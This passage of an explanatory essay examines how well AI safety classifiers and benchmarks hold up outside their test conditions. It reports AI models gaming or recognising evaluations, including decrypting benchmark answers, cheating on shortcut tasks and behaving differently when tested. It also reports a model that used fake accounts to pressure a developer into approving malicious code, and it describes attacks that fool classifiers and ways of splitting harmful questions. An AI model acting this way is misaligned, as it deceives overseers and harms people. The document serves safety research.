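| Answer everyone | 50 | 0 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Refuse accounts with a suspicious history | 10 | 95 | 195 | 595 |
| Answer only verified users | 2 | 350 | 370 | 450 |

Account history is the better rule if a miss is less than about 32 times as bad as a refusal, and verification is better if it is more. Neither is very accurate. Of the 135 people refused because of their history, 95 did nothing wrong.

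### What the rest of the conversation adds

The provider already has the rest of the conversation, so using it takes little extra effort. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers on single statements or instructions and on whole conversations. Of the 14 that worked well enough to compare, 12 had a higher F1 score on conversations about writing code, and 13 on conversations about cybersecurity. The average gain was over 5%. But in these artificial conversations the user's intention gradually became clear, and real users with something to hide may reveal less.

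Users can also lie. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that a classifier that infers context from the chat relies entirely on what the user types. Anyone can claim to be a penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic's guidance allows Claude to give people the benefit of the doubt, but also to decline when the harm would be serious enough if their story were false, which limits the damage from a lie but doesn't detect it.

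A harmful user can also leave out the revealing part. Wybitul describes splitting a question about hiding a virus from the immune system into a series of mundane ones, such as which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Each question could come from a biology student. If the user asks them in separate conversations, a classifier that reads one conversation at a time will miss the evidence, which is in the combination of questions.

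### What verification adds and costs

Wybitul proposes sorting sensitive knowledge into categories and requiring different evidence for each. In his biology example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. He puts the cost of an identity check at under $2 per user. He has not tested the proposal, but he estimates that even a crude version, requiring verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries.

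OpenAI already runs a scheme of this kind for cybersecurity. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how two access levels respond to the same request for a working exploit for a published flaw in web software. The default GPT-5.5 refuses. GPT-5.5 with trusted access, for users whom OpenAI has vetted, writes the exploit. When the user then asks to run it against a live website, that version declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which requires stronger verification, goes ahead. The access level is therefore a validity condition for any refusal rate that OpenAI publishes for these models, although it is not in the text of the request.

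Verifying someone's identity gives only indirect evidence of what they intend. A vetted tester can still attack a system without permission, and a thief can take over a vetted account. OpenAI therefore requires phishing-resistant logins. *Request Daybreak Access*, its application page for companies and security professionals, states that OpenAI does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

The scheme also burdens honest users. Wybitul notes that linking real names to requests risks surveillance and leaks. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), customers who want the more permissive models may face limits on "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps no record of their requests. OpenAI's help pages say individuals need a paid plan and a hardware security key, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted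 cyber access* reports that they must also pass a government ID check. A security company can meet such requirements more easily than a student can. Certificates are a greater obstacle because some countries don't issue them, and Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers who can't get one.

How serious these costs are depends on the provider's previous policy. Verification gives honest users a new option if the provider used to refuse everybody, but if it used to answer everybody, they lose the ability to get answers without being verified.

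### When the policy changes

A medical-education site may allow a photograph of a naked body that a children's site would block. Even when the photograph is complete, a classifier that gives both sites the same answer must be wrong for one of them.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image classifiers can follow such differences. Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting, and the majority answer was used. A fixed program then labelled the image by applying each policy's rules to those facts, so an image's label could change only if the policy changed. The test contains 2,000 cases built from 265 images and 28 policies. For 262 of the images, the right answer is "allow" under some policies and "block" under others.

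Every classifier received the policies as text along with the image. Song and colleagues measured F1 and a flip score, which is based on pairs of cases with the same image but opposite correct answers. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly. If half the correct answers are "block", a program that blocks everything has an F1 of about 67 and a flip score of zero.

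| Classifier | F1, first set of policies | F1, second set | Flip score, first set | Flip score, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model | 29.0 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a safety classifier | 63.6 | 54.7 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, a general model | 67.0 | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 |

GuardReasoner's F1 looks respectable, but its flip scores show that it hardly ever changes its answer correctly when the policy changes. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for this task to make PolicyShiftGuard-7B. They trained it on the first kind of policy but not the second, where its F1 is nearly 20 points lower.

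The alternative is to retrain the classifier whenever the policy changes. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tried this with five policies, ranging from one that allowed every image in the test to one that banned pictures of a kiss. People labelled the same images under each policy. After ordinary training on the most permissive policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 100 on that policy and 0 on the other four, because it had learned to call every image safe. Training on the strictest policy raised its score there from 70.3 to 84.4, but lowered its score on the most permissive one from 47.5 to 40.7. Retraining can therefore be a good choice if an operator has one policy that rarely changes. An operator with several policies would need a classifier for each, with its own labelled examples and error rates.

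Those retrained classifiers also received the policy's text during the test, so supplying it is not enough. A classifier trained under a single policy can get every training example right without using the policy's text, so its training has to include cases where a different policy would change the correct label.

Song and colleagues built this into the training. They paired a policy that blocks an image, $q^+$, with one that allows the same image, $q^-$, and added a penalty

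$$L=\max\bigl(0,\;m-[s(q^+)-s(q^-)]\bigr),$$

where $s$ is the classifier's score for "block". The penalty disappears only once the blocking policy produces a score at least $m$ higher than the allowing one. Without this term, the average F1 of the 7B model fell from 76.9 to 59.2, although the training examples were the same. On Piao and colleagues' images, the finished classifier scored 61.7, compared with 48.7 for the model it started from.

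Piao and colleagues had less success with their own method, which rewards the model for correct answers under a stated policy. Their best version scored 49.4 overall, compared with 48.7 for the untrained model. On the four policies that block anything, the untrained model's published scores average slightly higher.

Contrasting examples also helped in Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues' *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a classifier for text and images. An operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. After training on public datasets alone, the classifier found only 46% of violations in harm categories that differed from those in its training data, with an F1 of 61.1. Calvi and colleagues then added 4.4 million generated examples, many of which paired one text with a question it matched and a question about a related kind of harm, and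 F1 rose to 84.4. On a separate test, the final version scored 91.3, compared with 94.1 for a much larger model that reasons before answering. Both tests used generated pairs similar to the added training data, so the scores may overstate how well the method works.

If policies change often and the classifier was trained on contrasting ones, giving it the policy as an input therefore works better than retraining it. An operator can then change a rule by editing a sentence, but still has to measure the error rate under the new rule. A validity statement should name the versions of both the policy and the classifier.

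### New subject matter

A classifier can also fail because the text concerns a subject that its training barely covered. Kang and colleagues tested 19 classifiers in eight domains, including finance, law, education and computer code. They took more than 1,000 rules from over 150 published policies, used language models to write texts that broke each rule, and then rewrote the texts to comply. A selection of the results, with F1 first and the detection rate second, shows how uneven they are:

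| Classifier | EU data protection | Finance | Computer code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 78.2 / 87.8 | 90.4 / 86.0 | 63.8 / 54.6 | 85.0 / 90.0 |
| WildGuard | 66.4 / 90.2 | 86.5 / 77.1 | 55.0 / 50.3 | 80.2 / 86.2 |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 64.4 / 60.2 | 64.6 / 82.8 | 51.0 / 36.0 | 88.0 / 86.2 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 6.0 / 3.4 | 58.5 / 60.6 | 39.0 / 29.0 | 83.5 / 75.9 |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 3.3 / 1.8 |

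LlamaGuard 4 detects about three-quarters of the violations in cybersecurity but only about one in 30 in data protection. A developer who tested it only on cybersecurity would not discover the low detection rate in data protection. No classifier in the study detected more than 56.1% of the violations in computer code, so even the best one for that domain would miss about 44%.

A newer version of a classifier can do worse in some categories. LlamaGuard 2 did far better than LlamaGuard 4 on data protection. On rules for Instagram, LlamaGuard's average F1 rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth, but its hate speech score peaked in the third. Someone who updates a classifier because its average has improved may lose accuracy in the category they most need.

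Some of these failures come from differences in policy. Llama Guard classifiers judge texts against a fixed list of hazards, and a text that breaks a data-protection rule may be acceptable under that list. LlamaGuard 4's 3.4% detection rate could therefore reflect its policy rather than an inability to understand the texts. A tester could check by taking classifiers that accept a written policy, giving them the relevant rules and measuring again. If the misses disappeared, the policy was the problem, but if they remained, the classifier would probably need training on the subject.

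### From chat to agent records

The format of the text can matter as much as its subject. An AI agent's record contains the user's instructions, the agent's reasoning, its calls to software tools, what the tools returned and a final answer. The harmful part may be a single tool call, such as one that sends a private file to a stranger, even if the user's request was harmless.

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested the chat classifier Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B. Its F1 scores were between 65.5 and 86.0 on eight standard tests of prompts and answers, but only 9.8 on *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent records. A version with nearly seven times as many parameters scored 8.3 on *ATBench*, so size did not help. The tests differ in their cases as well as their formats, so the format may not explain the whole drop.

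The same thing happens with records of agents operating a computer. In *BraveGuard* (2026), off-the-shelf safety classifiers were right about only 38.8% of the records from an agent running on GPT-5.5, while classifiers trained on such records averaged 82.4%. The off-the-shelf classifiers often missed most of the unsafe records. *AgentDoG* (2026) suggests this is because most safety classifiers learn from single prompts or short dialogues. It also found that general-purpose models did much better than existing safety classifiers on agent records, so the evidence must be in the records.

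Training is the natural remedy here, and it may not need much data. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public collections and presented each in several formats: a prompt, an answer, a conversation, a record of one agent and a record of several agents. They trained Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B to label each version and to represent versions of the same case in similar ways. Its F1 on *ATBench* rose to 66.4, about the same as GPT-5.2's, while its scores on prompts and answers fell by an average of 0.35 points. Without the training to represent versions similarly, its F1 on *ATBench* reached only 42.6. The training included agent records, though not in *ATBench*'s format, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that the classifier will work on new subjects or tools.

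"Works on agent records" would still be too vague as a validity condition. *StepGuard* (2026) compares judging a finished record with judging each action separately. On whole records, a 4-billion-parameter classifier from *AgentDoG* did better than the model it was built from, but it did worse on single actions. An operator who wants to stop a harmful action before it happens needs the error rate for single actions, and can't infer it from the error rate for whole records.

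### How far the comparison with a covered face goes

If a user's purpose isn't stated in a request, a program that infers it from the wording relies on typical cases, as does a program that fills in the covered mouth in an image of a face. Only evidence from outside the input can help, such as the account's history for the request or another video frame for the face.

A request's hidden purpose is harder to deal with than a mouth hidden by a scarf, for two reasons. First, the scarf is usually visible, so a program can often detect that part of the face is missing, whereas a dual-use request may look ordinary. Second, another camera can show whether there is a mouth behind the scarf, but an identity check can't establish what somebody intends, and their intention may change after they get the answer.

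The comparison fails for a changed policy, because the question has changed and nothing is hidden. If the owner of a photo library decided that painted portraits no longer counted as faces, a detector that marked them would become wrong, even though the pictures and its output were the same as before. A clearer view of the portraits wouldn't help. If the classifier doesn't receive the policy, one could call the policy missing information, and the arithmetic of the 1,000 requests would then apply. But the operator wrote the policy and can easily supply it, while only the sender knows the purpose of a request.

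New subjects and formats are closer to a turned head, which Viola and Jones handled by training another detector.

### Departures that somebody chooses

Bad lighting does not get worse when a detector can cope with it, but people who want a harmful answer can keep changing a request until it gets through. They can change it in any way, including making it longer or adding typing errors, and can combine several changes.

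Kang and colleagues measured the difference this makes. They selected harmful texts that five of the better classifiers had all flagged correctly, then added a passage designed to mislead them. Some passages announced a false change in the list of forbidden categories, some set a distracting puzzle, and some told the classifier directly what to answer. A program then revised the passages repeatedly, using the classifiers' responses. The table compares the share of these texts that each classifier now missed with its F1 on ordinary texts, averaged over the study's 12 subject areas:

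| Classifier | Average F1 on ordinary texts | Missed after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 74.7 | 92.8% |
| MDJudge 2 | 74.4 | 77.6% |
| WildGuard | 72.1 | 19.8% |
| LLM Guard | 70.8 | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 70.7 | 67.7% |

The classifiers' F1 scores on ordinary texts are within four points of each other, and Granite Guardian, which scored highest, did worst under attack. Anyone choosing by F1 alone would probably have picked it. The attack results can't be read as miss rates for attacks in general, because all five classifiers had caught the selected texts in their original form, which makes those texts easier to detect than average.

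An average over natural inputs measures how often a random departure causes a miss, but an attacker needs only one departure that works. The chance of at least one miss grows with repeated attempts, just as the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the input. If one in 1,000 possible rewordings would get past the classifier, a test on natural rewordings would give a miss rate of only 0.1%. Yet an attacker who tried 1,000 of them at random would succeed 63% of the time, and with 5,000 attempts the figure would be more than 99%. Real attackers learn from each failure, as the program in Kang and colleagues' test did, so they may need far fewer attempts.

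A developer who reports an error rate for deliberately chosen departures should therefore also state how many attempts the testers made, whether they could see the classifier's score or only its label, and what they knew about how it worked. An operator can also enforce a limit on attempts, for example by suspending an account after repeated blocks.

How well a classifier resists attack also depends on the kind of harm, which a single figure for "robustness to attack" would hide. In Kang and colleagues' tests on rules from the EU's AI Act, attacks succeeded less often on texts about practices the law bans outright than on texts about less strictly regulated risks. WildGuard missed almost none of the banned practices.

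Even a classifier that resisted every such attack would not stop the 50 people with a harmful purpose in the earlier example. They don't need to disguise their request, because it is word for word the same as everyone else's.

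## The conditions attached to an evaluation result

Viola and Jones compared their detector with its rivals in a table, and took care over what each score refers to. With one exception, the scores come from the same 130 pictures, which contain 507 frontal faces. Each column is for a given number of false alarms (a selection):

| Detector | 10 | 65 | 78 | 95 | 422 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viola–Jones | 76.1% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
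| Rowley–Baluja–Kanade | 83.2% | – | – | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| Schneiderman–Kanade | – | 94.4% | – | – | – |
| Roth–Yang–Ahuja | – | – | (94.8%) | – | – |

The exception is the score in brackets, for which Roth, Yang and Ahuja removed five pictures with line drawings of faces, leaving 125 pictures and 483 faces. Viola and Jones presumed that the score would be lower on the full set. Roth, Yang and Ahuja's detector found about 458 of the 483 faces, so with the other 24 faces put back, its score could be anywhere from 90.3% to 95.1%. The Viola–Jones detector found about 467 faces in the full set at the same number of false alarms, so the other detector would have to find at least ten of the 24 to score higher.

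Viola and Jones also warned that the scores listed for the Rowley detector come from several versions of it. The makers of a fourth competing detector had tested it on only 23 of the pictures, so Viola and Jones ran their own detector on those 23 and reported the comparison separately.

They were less careful when they concluded that systems that do well on this set are "unlikely to be brittle". They generalised beyond the set without accounting for the profiles missing from it, although they had accounted for five missing pictures when comparing detectors.

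### What a score depends on

A language model's score on a safety benchmark depends on the prompts and on the *scorer*, the judge model, rubric and cut-off that turn the answers into a number. It also depends on the model version, the instructions and tools the model had, the interface the testers used and how many times they ran each prompt. Testers can therefore change a harm rate without changing the model. As Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a harm rate is not a property of the model alone.

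Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much a benchmark's results depend on its prompts and its scorer. They took five benchmarks of harmful requests, all with categories based on AI companies' usage policies, and separated each into its prompts and its scorer. They ran 13 open models on all the prompts and gave every answer to all five scorers. Because the scorers judged identical answers, chance variation in what the models wrote can't explain differences between their scores.

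The differences were sometimes large. On the prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, its own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers that way. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost anything that looks like an answer as unsafe, whereas the strictest of the others, from JailbreakBench, requires specific harmful details. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of comparisons between models because it gave nearly all of them the same score.

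In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, the unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when only the scorer changed and 0.099 when only the prompts changed. The scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and they call the comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive" because the sample is small. They also can't tell which part of a scorer is responsible, because they changed the judge model, rubric and cut-off together. Still, reporting a benchmark result with its prompts but not its scorer leaves out something that matters about as much as the prompts, and possibly more.

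The models at the top and bottom of the ranking changed little between benchmarks. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models altered to stop them refusing requests were always among the four least safe. In the middle, the ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. One model fine-tuned for finance had ranks spanning nine places out of 13. A single benchmark can therefore probably identify a very unsafe model, but it is a poor way to choose between two middling ones, which is the choice a buyer is more likely to face.

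### Construct validity

A benchmark can give repeatable scores and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a method from psychology to test whether a benchmark's questions about a kind of harm measure how models handle that harm. If two benchmarks' privacy questions both measure how models handle privacy, they should rank the models in much the same order. Those two rankings should match more closely than the rankings for privacy and another kind of harm within one benchmark. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

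Only four of the ten categories correlated more strongly across benchmarks than with other categories in the same benchmark, all by small margins. For fraud, the correlation was 0.84 across benchmarks and 0.81 with other categories within a benchmark. For privacy, it was 0.29 across benchmarks and 0.69 within one. Political campaigning and hate did almost as badly. The analysis is exploratory, partly because the researchers matched categories by name, and two benchmarks can use "privacy" for different things. A reader who sees only the two privacy scores also can't tell whether they measure the same thing.

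The scorers disagreed most on borderline prompts, such as those about how data breaches can expose private information. Some scorers count any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others count only step-by-step help. Some also penalise a model that refuses and then explains the subject.

These weaknesses are common. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

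A benchmark can inherit a validity condition from the material it borrows, as one example from the review shows. The AIME, an American mathematics exam, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles large, awkward numbers. This limit on the benchmark was unintended, like the face detector's rejection of profiles.

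Using many benchmarks at once doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that when statistical methods extract an underlying "ability" from many scores, that ability is often a stand-in for model size. Kearns's alternative accounts for size separately, and it better predicted scores on benchmarks it had not used.

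### The programming interface and the product

Most testers send prompts to a model through its API, the interface for software, while most users type into a website or an app. There, the company may add its own instructions, a moderation system and web search. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, checked whether testing through the API and through the website gives the same results. They put 401 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through OpenAI's API and through the ChatGPT website, with and without search, three times each. The questions came from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, and BBQ, a test for social bias.

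| Share of answers correct | API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, with search | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| BBQ, no search | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, with search | 77.8% | 75.9% |

On SafetyBench the API did better without search and the website did better with it, so no fixed correction, such as subtracting two points for the website, would work in both cases. The gaps on BBQ are small enough to be due to chance. The study treats each interface as a whole, so it can't show whether the instructions, the moderation or something else causes the differences.

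Many individual answers also changed between runs, which the averages don't show. Over three identical runs, the model answered between 6% and 21% of the questions inconsistently, depending on the test and the setting. Some of the disagreement between the API and the website is therefore random. On SafetyBench without search, answers differed 4.3% of the time between two API runs, 8.2% between two website runs, and 10.3% between an API run and a website run, so the choice of interface added some disagreement, but not much.

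Refusals were inconsistent too. The model refused outright on only four BBQ questions, three of them in just one run out of three. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a guardrail is "functionally useless" if users can get round it by asking again. Six refusals of questions about stereotypes are weak evidence for such a strong claim, but the number of runs does matter. If a model independently refuses a request nine times in ten, a user who asks five times has a 41% chance of getting an answer. A refusal rate from single runs should therefore be reported with the condition that the user asks only once.

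### What a clean result supports

Suppose testers run $n$ independent prompts and see no harmful answers. If the true harm rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The earlier example of a classifier that caught 59 of 59 harmful requests uses this calculation. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. According to Kaur, if a model produces no harmful outputs across them, we can claim with 95% confidence that its harm rate is below 0.57%, or one in 174. The statement "no harmful outputs observed" is also true, but readers may take it to mean much more.

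Kaur goes on to ask how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. She compares a model with harm rate $p$ to one that is half as harmful. Seeing no failures favours the safer model by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-p/2}{1-p}\right)^{n}.$$

For 520 prompts and a rate of 1%, the factor is about 14. Somebody who thought the two equally likely before the test should now be 93% sure of the safer one. For a rate of 0.1% the factor is 1.3, and the same person should be only 56% sure. From such figures Kaur builds a ladder of claims, with the number of prompts that each claim needs:

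| Claim after a test with no failures | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below about 3/n | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The result favours the safer model 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The result favours the safer model 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
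| The result favours the safer model 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench therefore supports fairly strong claims about common kinds of harm but almost none about rare ones. This is a problem if the most dangerous kinds are also the rarest. Kaur does not claim that any particular category is that rare, because nobody has good figures.

By this calculation, a single failure in 520 prompts can still be evidence for the safer model. A model with a harm rate of 1% should fail about five times in that many prompts, so one failure favours the safer model by nearly 7 to 1. However, if other testers can reproduce the failure, the model can give that harmful answer, and no number of runs without a failure could show otherwise.

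Showing that a new model is safer than the last one takes even more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model. Kaur puts the chance at 23% with 520 prompts.

All these numbers assume independent prompts. Benchmark builders often write many variants of one idea, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each group of variants and $\rho$ the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth about 274, and the bound would weaken from one in 174 to roughly one in 90. (This is a rough guide. Kaur recommends a model of the grouping for a published figure.)

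Testers also need to say what they counted. The model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is the rate users would want to know.

For rare harms, Kaur suggests a more discriminating test rather than a bigger one. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against a dangerous one. To provide equally strong evidence, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. The team's whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it sends, because each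 attempt builds on the last. The 90% figure also has to be measured by testing the team on models known to be dangerous. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

### The benchmark's questions and questions like them

The phrase "80% accurate" can refer to two quantities, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that evaluators say which one they mean. NIST's *New Report*, a summary published in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, measured on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which applies to the larger population of similar questions.

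Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and gives the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a large pool, its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the whole pool, has a 95% interval from about 72% to 88%. Running the same questions again won't narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the test can't establish which is better across the pool.

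Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because it is calculated as if the questions were a random sample. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling even in part. Generalized accuracy also covers only questions like those in the benchmark, and for a safety test, real requests may not be like them at all. Kaur compared the wording of two benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. However, those queries come from ordinary use, while the benchmarks imitate attackers, and nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

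NIST also distinguishes errors that tend to recur when a model is asked the same question again from errors that vary between runs. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of puzzles, one about simple tables of data and one about logical fallacies. The models answered a given table question more consistently than a given fallacy question, but some table questions were much harder than others. A model asked again may therefore correct a mistake on a fallacy question, but will probably repeat one on a table question.

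### Correcting for a different mix

Some departures from the test conditions need only arithmetic. If testers measured the error rate $e_k$ for each kind of case, and $w_k$ is the share of that kind in real use, the expected error rate in use is

$$e=\sum_k w_k e_k.$$

The same calculation adjusted Wiesbrock's accuracy on cats and dogs from 94% to 90.7% for photographs taken in Germany. It satisfies the three-part rule for corrections as long as the results are broken down by kind and the real proportion of each kind is known.

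Suppose a model gives unsafe answers in 2% of 900 single-request tests and 10% of 100 long test conversations. The overall rate is 2.8%. If 40% of real use is long conversations, the reweighted rate is $0.6\times2\%+0.4\times10\%=5.2\%$. The margin of error also grows, from about 1 percentage point to 2.4, because the result now depends heavily on only 100 conversations.

Now suppose that a tenth of real use involves images, which the testers never tried, and that the rest has the same mix as before. The tested kinds contribute $0.9\times5.2\%$, or 4.7%. Images could add between 0 and 10 percentage points, so the overall rate is between 4.7% and 14.7%, before allowing for sampling error. Reweighting can't narrow that range, but a developer can still publish it. If images made up only 0.1% of use, the gap would barely affect the average, though it would still matter to the people who send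 images.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar adjustment for safety benchmarks, multiplying each failure rate by how often that kind of request occurs. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. In a collection of real conversations, about 0.05% of requests involved self-harm and 0.14% involved hate. Multiplying these rates gives roughly 11 self-harm failures and 69 hate failures per million requests, so a twofold difference on the benchmark becomes a sixfold difference in use.

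The adjustment assumes that real requests about self-harm are as easy to recognise as those in the test, which is doubtful if the test requests are blunter. It also counts all failures equally, however much harm they do. Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to grade severity, but only 36 of the 210 they reviewed distinguish between levels of harm. They also recommend that a benchmark list the risks it covers and those it omits, but found that only 34% were explicit about this. Without such a list, nobody can tell which parts of real use are untested.

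If the testers kept the models' answers, they can easily correct for a change of scorer by giving the same answers to the new scorer, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did. A new model version, tool or interface produces new answers, so the testers have to run the test again.

### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that its situation is probably a test. It is the hardest departure from test conditions to deal with, because the condition that changes is whether the model is being tested. A picture of a face is the same whether or not Viola and Jones put it in their test set, but a language model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

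In some tests, models now almost always recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. Models can recognise other kinds of tests too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers.

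The 96% figure is how often the model considered the possibility of being tested, but a model can suspect a test without behaving differently. Anthropic's narrower measure uses the model's internal activations to assess whether awareness shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic found that it did in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, according to cheema's (2026) LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The criticism is reasonable, because without a direction a reader doesn't know whether to adjust the published results up or down.

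At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose and telling it a wrong one changed its results substantially in opposite directions.

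A small experiment with another Anthropic model gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's changed little, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work "very tentative", and the chart covers one task. The results may not conflict with OpenAI's, since the added line hints at what the test is for as well as revealing that it is a test.

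Discarding the runs in which the model suspected a test may leave too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. If the model suspects a test in 96% of 500 runs, 20 are left. With no failures in 20 runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 14%. Those 20 may also be unusual scenarios, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The other 480 runs may provide less evidence than 480 independent runs would. Kaur observes that a model that infers it is under test might adopt one policy for the whole evaluation. Hundreds of answers without failures would then reflect a single decision to behave well, and more prompts would add little evidence.

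The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to tell from real use. There is some evidence for this, though again it comes from one task. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the tasks in peralice's own benchmark, which are deliberate traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have a loophole. A tester who used only obvious traps would have underestimated the model's tendency to cheat.

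Realism has limits, though. Models are getting better at spotting tests, so a scenario that one version doesn't recognize as a test may not work on the next. The OpenAI results also suggest that hiding the test is not enough if the model still misreads what the situation calls for. A test with access to the real world can also hurt people. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. When AISI replayed the scenario in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too.

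Newer Claude models behaved better in that scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. A lower attack rate fits both explanations, but we would expect the improvement to carry over to real use only if it came from better training.

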